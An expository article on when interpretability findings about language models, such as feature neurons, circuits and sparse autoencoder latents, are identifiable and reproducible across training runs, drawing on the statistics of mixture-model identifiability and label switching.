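# When interpretability findings are identifiable and reproducible across training runs

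## What it means for a finding about a network to be identifiable or reproducible

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's outputs in terms of its parts. Their findings about language models often describe what one part does, such as "this unit detects French text". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) reported such units in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. They searched for a single unit whose average activity over a passage distinguished French from the other languages in European Parliament texts. Then they held the unit at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The prediction loss on French passages rose by 8% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and by 0.2% in the largest (6.9 billion), while the loss on other text hardly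 rose. However, the French unit also fired on French names in passages that were not French.

Suppose someone trains the same model again from a different random start. Whether "this unit detects French text" is true of the second model depends on what the claim requires. It probably doesn't require the unit to be in the same position, since the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. It might require that some single unit in the new model separates French from other text, or that silencing this unit does similar damage. Or it might require only that the model represents French somewhere, even if the signal is spread across fifty units. A second model could easily meet this last requirement without having a French unit.

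### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ (leaving out some normalisation steps) as

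$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads. Each head computes how much weight one position should give to the others, and carries a weighted mix of their information across. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

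Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of $\sigma(W_1h+b_1)$ is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. "Activations" also refers to the other vectors inside the network, including the residual stream.

It is natural to study what each neuron does, because the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, which makes neurons preferred axes. The residual stream has no such axes. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. A layer may represent far more features than it has dimensions.

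A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out some behaviour. The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour on its own. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measure faithfulness with pairs of prompts such as "The books on the table" and "The book on the table". They switch the network from the plural prompt to the singular one and measure how far its output shifts from plural towards singular verbs. They then make the same switch with everything outside the circuit frozen at its plural-prompt values, and measure the shift again. Faithfulness is the second shift divided by the first, and the best score is 1.

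Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes those choices, so the same seed should give the same run, but in practice that holds only roughly. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of interventions on model internals, reports that rerunning one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor moved several detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

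### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and nobody knows which directions, researchers need a tool to find them. The commonest is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $n$ entries, with $n$ normally much larger than $d$,

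$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate $z_i$ is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is its encoder vector, which detects something in $x$, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which writes that something back into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

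$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want few nonzero latents, but a count of them has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so can't guide training. They use the L1 penalty instead. This penalty shrinks every active latent towards zero, including those that should be large. It can also be reduced without changing the reconstruction, by halving a latent's encoder vector and bias and doubling its decoder vector. As *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, this kind of rescaling can reduce the penalty without limit, which is why researchers usually constrain every decoder vector to have length one.

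A TopK SAE drops the penalty. Its encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})),$$

which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. The researcher picks the number of active latents directly instead of hunting for a $\lambda$ that happens to produce it. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and they trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

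Neither loss contains a term for whether a latent matches anything the network uses. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could scatter latents densely over the whole space and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but its dictionary would have no structure worth interpreting. So a low loss is weak evidence that the dictionary is the right one, or that a single right one exists.

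### What identifiable means

Whether a single right answer exists, given the evidence, is a question that statisticians have a definition for. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. The parameter is identifiable if different values always give different distributions of the data:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

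Identifiability is defined in terms of whole distributions, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. If two parameter values give the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

Strict identifiability is often too strong a requirement. The normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ depends on $\sigma$ only through $\sigma^2$, so if negative values of $\sigma$ are allowed, $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ give the same distribution. This ambiguity is known and harmless. To allow for such ambiguities, let $G$ be a group of transformations of the parameter, meaning that any two can be combined into another in $G$ and each can be undone by one in $G$. The parameter is identifiable up to $G$ if $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$ exactly when some transformation in $G$ turns $\theta_1$ into $\theta_2$.

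Whether a finding is identifiable depends heavily on the choice of $G$. For an SAE, $G$ must include reordering of the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains that shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way leaves the function and its features unchanged, though the weight matrices may look nothing alike. A larger $G$ makes identifiability easier to achieve but less useful. If the data determined a dictionary only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map, we would learn almost nothing about which individual directions are features.

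Barez and colleagues apply the idea to SAEs by assuming that activations come from a true dictionary $D^*$ and sparse coefficients $z^*$, so that $h = D^*z^* + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise. They call an SAE identifiable if its training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to unavoidable symmetries such as permutation and rescaling. This definition combines the questions of whether the activations determine $D^*$ and whether training finds it. The questions are better kept separate because better optimisation can solve the problem only if the activations determine $D^*$. Otherwise, researchers need stronger assumptions or new kinds of evidence.

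Circuits and other explanations have no distribution $P_\theta$, so the term "identifiable" has to be extended to cover them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards, and in very small networks they found many that did. Whether an explanation is identifiable in this sense depends on what evidence the standards allow. Anyone with the Pythia weights can run any text through the model and see how the French unit responds, so the unit's activations are unambiguous. But the model's predictions alone cannot establish whether a French unit exists, because a network with a different internal structure could make the same predictions.

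### Three ways to repeat a finding

A finding is reproducible if it turns up again when the run is repeated, and much depends on which run that is.

In a network rerun, researchers train the network again from a new seed. If no French unit appears the second time, the original finding is still true of the original network, but researchers can no longer claim that this architecture, trained on this data, produces a French unit. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study training dynamics, cites a case from Rivière and Trott (2025) in which networks trained from different seeds all have attention heads that work out which sense of a word is meant, but the layers of the heads most responsible vary. Strong universality means that different runs learn the same units, whereas weak universality means that they build the same kind of algorithm from different units.

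In a tool rerun, researchers keep the network frozen and refit the interpretability tool from a new seed. With SAEs, many latents from one run are often missing from the next, and the network can't be the cause because it hasn't changed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes two explanations for a missing latent. Its direction may be absent from the new dictionary, or the new SAE may have covered the same region of activation space with a different set of vectors. In the second case, the region recurs even though its individual directions do not.

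Reruns of a tool also need to start from different random seeds. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. Another study from about the same time as theirs matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs on adjacent layers, and the shared seed probably contributed to its good results.

Prompt resampling also leaves the network unchanged and repeats the analysis on a new sample of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits on three standard language tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They bootstrapped the prompts, drawing 100 new sets from the original with replacement, and searched for a circuit with each set. The Jaccard index of two circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by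 the number that appear in either, averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. One cause of the differences is that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the exact importance scores had a standard deviation of about half their mean, and with a popular fast approximation the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A circuit that changes when the prompts are resampled may be based on too few prompts or too noisy an estimate.

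Circuits can change when the new prompts are of a different kind. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The network itself seems to handle differently worded versions of one task in different ways. This is somewhat at odds with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who got fairly stable circuits from paraphrased prompts, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. The choice of task does not explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues also saw circuits change with the template on the two tasks that Méloux and colleagues paraphrased. The method may explain part of it, because Méloux and colleagues combined scores over a whole set of prompts before picking a circuit, while Wu and colleagues picked one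 for each prompt.

### Why one property does not imply the other

A finding can recur across training runs even when the data do not determine it. Consider a very small autoencoder that multiplies a number $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and is trained to return $x$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ does this perfectly, so the data determine the product but not $a$ itself. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps $a^2 - b^2$ at its starting value. A run that starts at $a=2$, $b=0$ therefore ends near $a=2.06$, $b=0.49$, and a run that starts at $a=0$, $b=2$ ends with those values swapped. If training includes weight decay, a small penalty on $a^2+b^2$, both runs instead end with $a$ and $b$ equal and just below 1. Someone who only trained with weight decay, from starts like these, would see the same $a$ every time and could easily conclude that the data had determined it.

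In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for linear autoencoders, $\hat{x} = WEx$. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged. Under idealised gradient descent from independent random starts, two runs almost surely produce different relative distances between inputs in the hidden layer, and more training data does not remove the difference. With weight decay, or with $W$ tied to the transpose of $E$, the best solutions for a given training sample all have the same relative distances. The individual hidden units can still differ between runs, because rotating the hidden vectors changes no distance.

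Agreement across seeds is still some evidence that a method has found the right objects. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls it "suggestive" of this, but ranks it below faithfulness to the network's mechanism. That ranking seems right, because a training procedure can easily produce agreement even when the objects are wrong.

It is just as easy to construct the reverse case, in which runs disagree about something the data fully determine. Suppose the data form three tight, equally large clusters around 0, 1 and 10, and an algorithm places three centres to minimise the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The best answer is unique up to the order of the centres. If the algorithm starts with one centre near 0 and two near 10 and improves them step by step, the first centre settles at 0.5, between the clusters at 0 and 1, while the other two split the cluster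 at 10. No small adjustment improves this arrangement, but a run with different starting centres can find all three clusters.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima, so different seeds lead to different ones. That is plausible, but disagreement alone cannot establish it, because SAEs would also learn different features on different seeds if the activations did not determine a unique dictionary. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about circuits, where non-identifiability would persist with infinite samples, but some of the instability they measured might shrink with more data or better estimators. Comparing the final losses helps somewhat. If one SAE ends with a clearly higher loss than another of the same design on the same activations, it has stopped short of the best solution. If the losses match but the features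 differ, the activations may not determine the features, or both runs may have stopped at equally poor optima.

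## Mixture models and when hidden components are fixed by the data

Since the early 1960s, statisticians have studied when data determine their hidden causes in a simpler setting than SAEs, the mixture model.

In a finite mixture, each observation comes from one of several hidden components, and nobody records which. Someone who measures fish from a pond with three species, without noting the species, gets lengths from a mixture of three distributions. If component $k$ has distribution $f_{\theta_k}$ and supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the observations, the data follow

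$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \pi_k f_{\theta_k}(x), \qquad \pi_k > 0, \quad \sum_k \pi_k = 1.$$

Teicher (1961), in *Identifiability of Mixtures*, began the study of when $f$ determines the components and their shares. Let $G$ be the distribution that puts weight $\pi_k$ on the point $\theta_k$. A class of mixtures is identifiable if no two different $G$ in the class give the same $f$. $G$ doesn't depend on the order in which we list the species, so statisticians call such a class "identifiable up to label swapping". With $r$ components, there are $r!$ ways to list the same $G$. This doesn't affect identifiability, but it complicates comparing two fits.

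### A test for whole families

Yakowitz and Spragins showed in 1968 that finite mixtures of a family of distributions are identifiable exactly when the family is linearly independent. A family is linearly independent if a weighted sum of finitely many distinct members, with negative weights allowed, is zero everywhere only when all the weights are zero.

The proof is short. Suppose two mixtures agree everywhere. Subtracting one from the other gives

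$$\sum_i c_i f_{\theta_i}(x) = 0,$$

where $c_i$ is the weight of $\theta_i$ in the first mixture minus its weight in the second. Linear independence makes every $c_i$ zero, so the mixtures were the same. In the other direction, suppose such a relation holds with some nonzero $c_i$. Every density integrates to 1, so the $c_i$ add up to zero, and the positive ones add up to some $s$ and the negative ones to $-s$. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $s$ leaves a mixture on each side. The two are equal as distributions and have no component in common.

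Uniform distributions fail the test. The uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ is an even mixture of the uniforms on $[0,\tfrac12]$ and $[\tfrac12,1]$, so the data can't determine whether there is one component or two. Gaussians pass, which we can show by supposing that a weighted sum of distinct Gaussian densities is zero everywhere. We divide the sum by the widest Gaussian (or, among equally wide ones, the one with the largest mean). Far to the right, every other term approaches zero, so the coefficient of that Gaussian must be zero. Repeating the argument shows that all the other coefficients are zero too. Holzmann, Munk and Gneiting's *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions* uses tail arguments of this kind for many other families, including $t$ distributions with varying degrees of freedom.

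Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that finite mixtures of Gaussians are identifiable but noted that Gaussian mixtures in general are not. For example, a mixture of Gaussians with variance 1 whose means follow a standard Gaussian is the same distribution as a single Gaussian with variance 2.

It is hard to guess from a family's shape whether its mixtures are identifiable. Holzmann and colleagues split a triangular density into three smaller triangular ones. Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *On the identifiability of Dirichlet mixture models*, found a similar identity for Dirichlet distributions, which describe sets of proportions that add up to one. In the simplest case, the uniform density on $[0,1]$ is an even mixture of the rising density $2x$ and the falling density $2(1-x)$, and all three belong to the family. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter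 for each proportion, and mixtures become identifiable again if every component's parameters must add up to the same known total. But the number of components can then depend on which total is assumed. The uniform density has total 2 and the other two have total 3, so an analyst who fixes the total at 2 finds one component, and an analyst who fixes it at 3 finds two in the same data.

### Two coins

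A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it once and puts it back. However many times they do this, the data can determine only the overall share of heads, which is 0.5. An equal mix of coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same share, and so does a bag of fair coins.

If each coin is tossed twice, the data also determine the average of $p^2$, the chance of two heads, which is $(0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34$. This excludes the bag with 0.4 and 0.6, which would give 0.26. However, a bag in which 36% of the coins have probability 0.1 and 64% have probability 0.725 also gives exactly 0.5 and 0.34, so two tosses per coin are not enough to identify the bag.

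That bag is one of infinitely many that fit the data. Write the two probabilities as $0.5-a$ and $0.5+b$. For the mean to be 0.5, their shares must be $b/(a+b)$ and $a/(a+b)$, which makes the variance of $p$ equal to $ab$. The bag then fits the data as long as $ab = 0.34 - 0.25 = 0.09$. The true bag has $a=b=0.3$, and the rival has $a=0.4$ and $b=0.225$. For any lower probability between 0 and 0.32, there is a higher one that fits the data.

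A third toss is enough to identify the bag. The third moment of $p$ about its mean is $ab(b-a)$, and since the data already fix $ab$, they now fix $b-a$ too. Only one pair of positive numbers has a given product and difference, so $a$ and $b$ are determined. The chance of three heads is 0.26 for the true bag and about 0.244 for the rival.

This argument assumed two kinds of coin. A bag with three kinds, which land heads never, half the time and always, in shares of 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18, also matches the true bag on all three moments. A fourth toss distinguishes the two bags, because the chance of four heads is 0.2056 for the true bag and 0.22 for this one. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) give the general rule in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*. With $m$ kinds of coin, $2m-1$ tosses per coin are enough to rule out every other bag with at most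 $m$ kinds, a result that goes back to Teicher. With $2m$ tosses per coin, no other bag fits, however many kinds it has.

The same bounds hold for components of any shape if the observations come in groups and the analyst knows that each group shares a component. Richer observations allow smaller groups. If every $k$ of the $m$ components are linearly independent, groups of $n$ observations are enough when $2m-1 \le (k-1)n$. Ten kinds of coin need 19 tosses per group, because a toss has only two outcomes and any three coins are therefore linearly dependent. With ten kinds of six-sided die, four rolls per group are enough if every six kinds are linearly independent.

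### Three views of one hidden class

The repeated observations don't have to be alike. A doctor might run three different tests on each patient while the disease stays hidden. In a latent class model each subject belongs to one of $r$ hidden classes, and within a class the observed variables are independent of each other. For three variables,

$$P(X_1=u, X_2=v, X_3=w) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \pi_i\, p_{i1}(u)\, p_{i2}(v)\, p_{i3}(w).$$

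The data determine this three-way array. The question is whether it splits into $r$ such products in only one way.

With only two variables, the array of joint probabilities usually doesn't determine the hidden classes. The array is a matrix $A^\top \Pi B$, where row $i$ of $A$ is the distribution of the first variable in class $i$, row $i$ of $B$ is the distribution of the second, and $\Pi$ has the class shares on its diagonal. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged, as in the linear autoencoders of the previous section. The new factors must still be valid probabilities, but this usually leaves a continuum of choices.

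A third variable removes this freedom. Make a separate table of the first two variables for each outcome $w$ of the third. All these tables $P_w$ share the same $A$ and $B$ and differ only in the diagonal matrix between them. If $A$ and $B$ are square and invertible,

$$P_w P_{w'}^{-1} = A^\top D\, (A^\top)^{-1},$$

where $D$ is diagonal with entries $p_{i3}(w)/p_{i3}(w')$. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the class distributions, and they are unique up to scale if the ratios differ between classes. For the bag with 0.2 and 0.8, with heads and tails on the third toss as $w$ and $w'$,

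$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.26 & 0.08\\ 0.08 & 0.08\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.08\\ 0.08 & 0.26\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25, the odds of heads for the two coins. Its eigenvectors, scaled to add up to one, are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$.

Joseph Kruskal proved a more general theorem in 1977 that doesn't need invertible matrices. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. It can be well below the ordinary rank, since two identical rows are enough to bring it down to 1. Let $I_j$ be the Kruskal rank of the matrix whose rows are the class distributions of variable $j$. If every class has a positive share and

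$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

the array determines all the shares and class distributions up to label swapping. Two different coins tossed three times give $2+2+2=6$, which is exactly enough. Three different coins also give 6, but they need 8.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, extended this to more than three variables by sorting them into three groups and treating each group as one variable with many outcomes. Five tosses of three different coins become two pairs and a single toss. A pair of tosses has Kruskal rank 3, so the total is $3+3+2=8$, in agreement with Teicher's $2m-1$. For $r$ classes and $p$ yes-or-no variables, they put $\lceil \log_2 r\rceil$ variables in each of two groups, where $\lceil \cdot \rceil$ means rounding up. Each group then has at least $r$ joint outcomes and normally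 has Kruskal rank $r$. One more variable adds 2, which makes $2r+2$. So

$$p \ge 2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1$$

variables are enough, and a thousand classes need only 21.

### What "generic" leaves out

The groups don't always have Kruskal rank $r$. For example, if two classes have the same distribution, their shares can vary freely as long as their sum stays the same. Allman and colleagues therefore prove that their models are generically identifiable, which means that every exception satisfies some fixed polynomial equation in the parameters. The exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space, like a curve drawn in a square, so parameters picked at random will almost surely not be among them.

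This explained why biologists had long been able to classify bacteria with mixtures of yes-or-no variables, apparently without trouble, although statisticians had proved that such mixtures are not strictly identifiable. Counting parameters would not have explained it, because a model can have fewer parameters than free probabilities and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no variables, which has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities. The distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings typically share one distribution.

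The parameters in a real problem are not picked at random, though, and may be among the exceptions. By the bound above, a model with four classes and five yes-or-no variables is generically identifiable. A bag with four kinds of coin, each tossed five times, fits that description but is not identifiable, because four kinds need seven tosses. Every such bag is an exception because a coin has the same probability of heads on every toss.

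Exceptions can also be cases that a researcher would naturally assume, such as independence between hidden traits. Gu (2022), in *Blessing of Dependence*, studied models with several hidden yes-or-no traits, such as infections, in which each observed test depends on one trait. If every trait has exactly two tests, the parameters are identifiable if and only if the traits are statistically dependent. Each trait needs three views, but its own tests provide only two. If it is correlated with a second trait, the second trait's tests serve as the third view.

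### More components than the truth

Allman and colleagues assume that the number of classes is known. Often it isn't, and analysts choose a number they expect to be too large. Suppose the data come from a single standard Gaussian and someone fits

$$w\,N(\mu_1, 1) + (1-w)\,N(\mu_2, 1).$$

The fit is perfect if $\mu_1=\mu_2=0$, for any $w$, or if $w=1$ and $\mu_1=0$, for any $\mu_2$. Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, describe these two continua of solutions in general. A surplus component can have zero weight and any parameters, or it can duplicate a true component and take any part of its weight. They call this non-identifiability much stronger than the ambiguity of labels, which leaves only finitely many equivalent answers.

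In Teicher's terms, though, all these answers are the same $G$, with its whole weight on the point 0. The data don't determine how that weight is divided among the fitted components. An analyst with unlimited data could still drop the empty components, merge the duplicates and add up their weights. *CliPS* (2026), a method for finding clusters in fitted mixtures, recommends this. The analyst could then say that there is a component at 0, but not that component 2 makes up 30% of the data.

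With limited data the duplicates only roughly coincide, and the estimates are much less accurate than usual. In *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018) fitted an equal-weight mixture of $N(\theta,1)$ and $N(-\theta,1)$ to $n$ observations from a standard Gaussian, so the true $\theta$ is 0. The error in $\theta$ shrank like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$, because the fitted mixture has mean 0 and variance $1+\theta^2$. The data determine the variance, and therefore $\theta^2$, to within about $n^{-1/2}$, so they determine $\theta$ only to within about $n^{-1/4}$. Ten thousand observations can easily leave the two components about 0.1 on either side of the truth, and halving that error takes sixteen times as much data. When Dwivedi and colleagues fixed the weights at unequal values, the error shrank at the usual rate, because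 a nonzero $\theta$ then also shifts the mean. In their simulations, however, the slow rate was typical of mixtures with too many components.

The fitting algorithm also slows down. The standard method, expectation–maximisation, alternates between guessing which component produced each observation and updating the components. In the even mixture, with unlimited data, each round replaces $\theta$ with roughly $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$. Going from 1 to 0.1 takes about 50 rounds, but reaching 0.01 takes about 5,000. The later rounds change the likelihood so little that someone using it to decide when to stop would probably have stopped long before then.

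Bayesian methods produce a distribution over answers, the posterior, instead of a single best answer. The posterior also depends on a prior chosen in advance. The prior's influence normally fades as data accumulate, but Rousseau and Mengersen proved that it persists when a mixture has surplus components. Suppose each component has $d$ parameters, and the prior density of the weights $\pi_j$ is proportional to $\prod_j \pi_j^{\alpha-1}$. If $\alpha < d/2$, the posterior weights of the surplus components shrink toward zero as the data grow. If $\alpha > d/2$, the surplus components remain as near-duplicates with substantial weights. Rousseau and Mengersen recommend a small $\alpha$ because otherwise the components that merge, and how they divide the weight, can vary.

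*Bayesian heterogeneous copula mixtures with nonparametric margins* (2026) reports an experiment in which the predictions approached the truth but the estimated components did not. The experiment fitted a two-component mixture to data generated from one component, with $d=1$ and $\alpha=1$. As the sample grew from 200 to 800, the error of the predicted distribution fell by about two thirds. But the smaller component's average weight fell only from 0.23 to 0.21, and about 80% of the posterior stayed outside a small region around the true parameter.

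### From mixtures to features

Researchers who look for features have much the same problem. They see activation vectors but not the properties of the text that caused them, and they must choose a dictionary size without knowing how many features there are. An SAE with too many latents might split one feature among several latents, as a mixture with too many components does with a single true component.

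The need for several views also carries over, but it is less clear what the views would be. Running the network on more text is like drawing more coins. It improves the estimate of the distribution of activations but adds no view of any one activation. The coordinates of an activation vector can't serve as the views in Kruskal's theorem, because those must be independent once the hidden cause is known. If we know only that the French feature is active, the coordinates are still dependent, because other features are active at the same time and each of them moves many coordinates together.

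The main difference between features and mixture components is that several features can apply to the same input. A passage can be French, legal and polite at once, whereas a fish belongs to only one species. *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) explains that a mixture model assigns each observation to a single component, while a latent factor model builds it as a weighted sum of some or all of the factors, plus noise. SAEs are built on the latent factor assumption.

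A model with on/off features becomes a mixture if every combination of features counts as a separate class. *Bayesian Pyramids* (Gu and Dunson, 2021) does this for hidden yes-or-no traits, so $K$ traits become $2^K$ classes. Twenty traits make more than a million classes, but the bound of Allman and colleagues would require only 41 yes-or-no variables. However, that bound holds only generically, which allows exceptions. Mixtures built from twenty traits are such a special kind of million-class mixture that they could all be exceptions, like the four coins, so Gu and Dunson had to prove separate conditions on which traits affect which variables. Features in a network also vary in strength, so the number of combinations isn't finite.

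Adding features together creates an ambiguity that mixtures don't have. Suppose two on/off features, the first of which marks French text, add the vectors $a$ and $b$ to a baseline of zero. The activations then cluster around the four points $0$, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. If the noise is Gaussian, a mixture model with four components recovers these points, but any of them could be the baseline. Starting from $a$, for example, the vectors $-a$ ("not French") and $b$ produce the same four points. Gu excludes this kind of flip by assuming that having a trait always makes certain test results more likely. Activation vectors have no such natural direction, so researchers rely on sparsity. If most text is not French, a "French" feature is active less often than a "not French" one, so a method that favors few active features will select "French".

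## Matching components between runs and testing the match

Two fits of a mixture model usually list the components in different orders, even when the data fully determine what the components are. To compare the fits, we have to decide which component in one corresponds to which in the other. Two SAEs trained from different seeds pose the same problem, with thousands of latents instead of a handful of components. Statisticians have worked on the mixture version since the 1990s, and most ways of comparing SAEs resemble methods they tried.

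### Label switching

A Bayesian analysis of a mixture model usually produces many samples from the posterior, each with a value for every weight and component parameter. Renumbering the components leaves the likelihood unchanged. If the prior also treats all components alike, as it usually does, the posterior contains $k!$ equivalent copies of every solution with $k$ components, which is 6 copies for three components and 3,628,800 for ten. As the sampler takes random steps through the parameter space, it may cross from one copy to another, which is called label switching.

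Suppose a pond has two species of fish, with mean lengths of 10 and 30 centimetres. If the sampler spends half its time under each labelling, the means of component 1 and component 2 will both average 20 centimetres, which is not the mean length of either species.

Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, estimated the difference between two component means from three samplers. The first switched labels freely, and its estimate was formally correct but didn't show how far apart the groups were. The second never switched labels and gave a usable estimate, but it explored only one copy of the posterior. The third switched once, at random, and its estimate was wrong. A sampler that never switches isn't obviously the safe choice, because Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, points out that a sampler has to switch labels to converge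 to the full posterior.

The same goes for SAEs. Averaging the decoder vector of latent 512 over ten runs would just average ten unrelated vectors.

### Remedies and their counterparts in interpretability

The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint, such as numbering the components so that $\mu_1 < \mu_2 < \dots < \mu_k$. This works only if the chosen parameter separates the components, which Papastamoulis says is rarely true. Suppose two components have means 5.0 and 5.1 and standard deviations 1 and 3, and each mean varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 36% of the samples will have the means in the wrong order. After sorting by mean, the average standard deviations will be about 1.7 and 2.3 instead of 1 and 3. Sorting by standard deviation would have worked here, but Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2021) note in *pivmet* that some clusters may differ in their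 means and others in their variances, so no single ordering suits them all. Zhu and Fan (2018) point out in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models* that in high dimensions it is hard to know what to sort by. An SAE's latents could be sorted by how often they fire, but with thousands of latents, many fire at nearly the same rate, so small differences between runs would change the order.

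A method that Matthew Stephens published in 2000 compares what the components do with the data. For each sample $t$, it computes the probability $p^{(t)}_{ik}$ that observation $i$ came from component $k$. It then looks for a permutation $\tau_t$ for each sample, and one consensus matrix $q$, that minimise

$$\sum_t \sum_i \sum_k p^{(t)}_{i\tau_t(k)} \log \frac{p^{(t)}_{i\tau_t(k)}}{q_{ik}}.$$

This sum is zero if every relabelled sample agrees with the consensus, and grows as they diverge. The algorithm starts from any labelling, averages the matrices to get $q$, relabels each sample to bring it as close as possible to $q$, and repeats until nothing improves. The equivalent in interpretability is to match latents by the inputs on which they fire instead of by their vectors. The main drawback is storage. For 16,384 latents and a million tokens, a full table has 16 billion entries per run,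 though nearly all are zero.

Pivot methods replace the consensus with a fixed reference. In one version, the analyst picks a good sample and permutes every other sample to resemble it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* similarly uses one SAE run as the anchor and searches the other runs for each of the anchor's latents. This comparison misses any feature that the anchor lacks.

Egidi and colleagues look for $k$ observations, one per group, that the sampler never puts in the same group. They call these observations pivots and name each component after the pivot it contains. A researcher does much the same when defining "the French latent" as whichever latent fires most on a certain French passage. Perfectly separated pivots may not exist, in which case Egidi and colleagues discard every sample in which two pivots share a group. The remaining samples then describe the posterior only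 conditional on the pivots being separate. Copying this step would bias a test of reproducibility, because if a researcher discarded every run without a clear French latent, all the remaining runs would have one.

Probabilistic relabelling gives each of the $k!$ permutations a probability and averages over them, rather than choosing one. This is practical only for small $k$. For SAEs, optimal transport can do something similar at a larger scale by dividing one latent's match among several latents in the other run. This could help when one SAE splits a feature that the other represents with a single latent.

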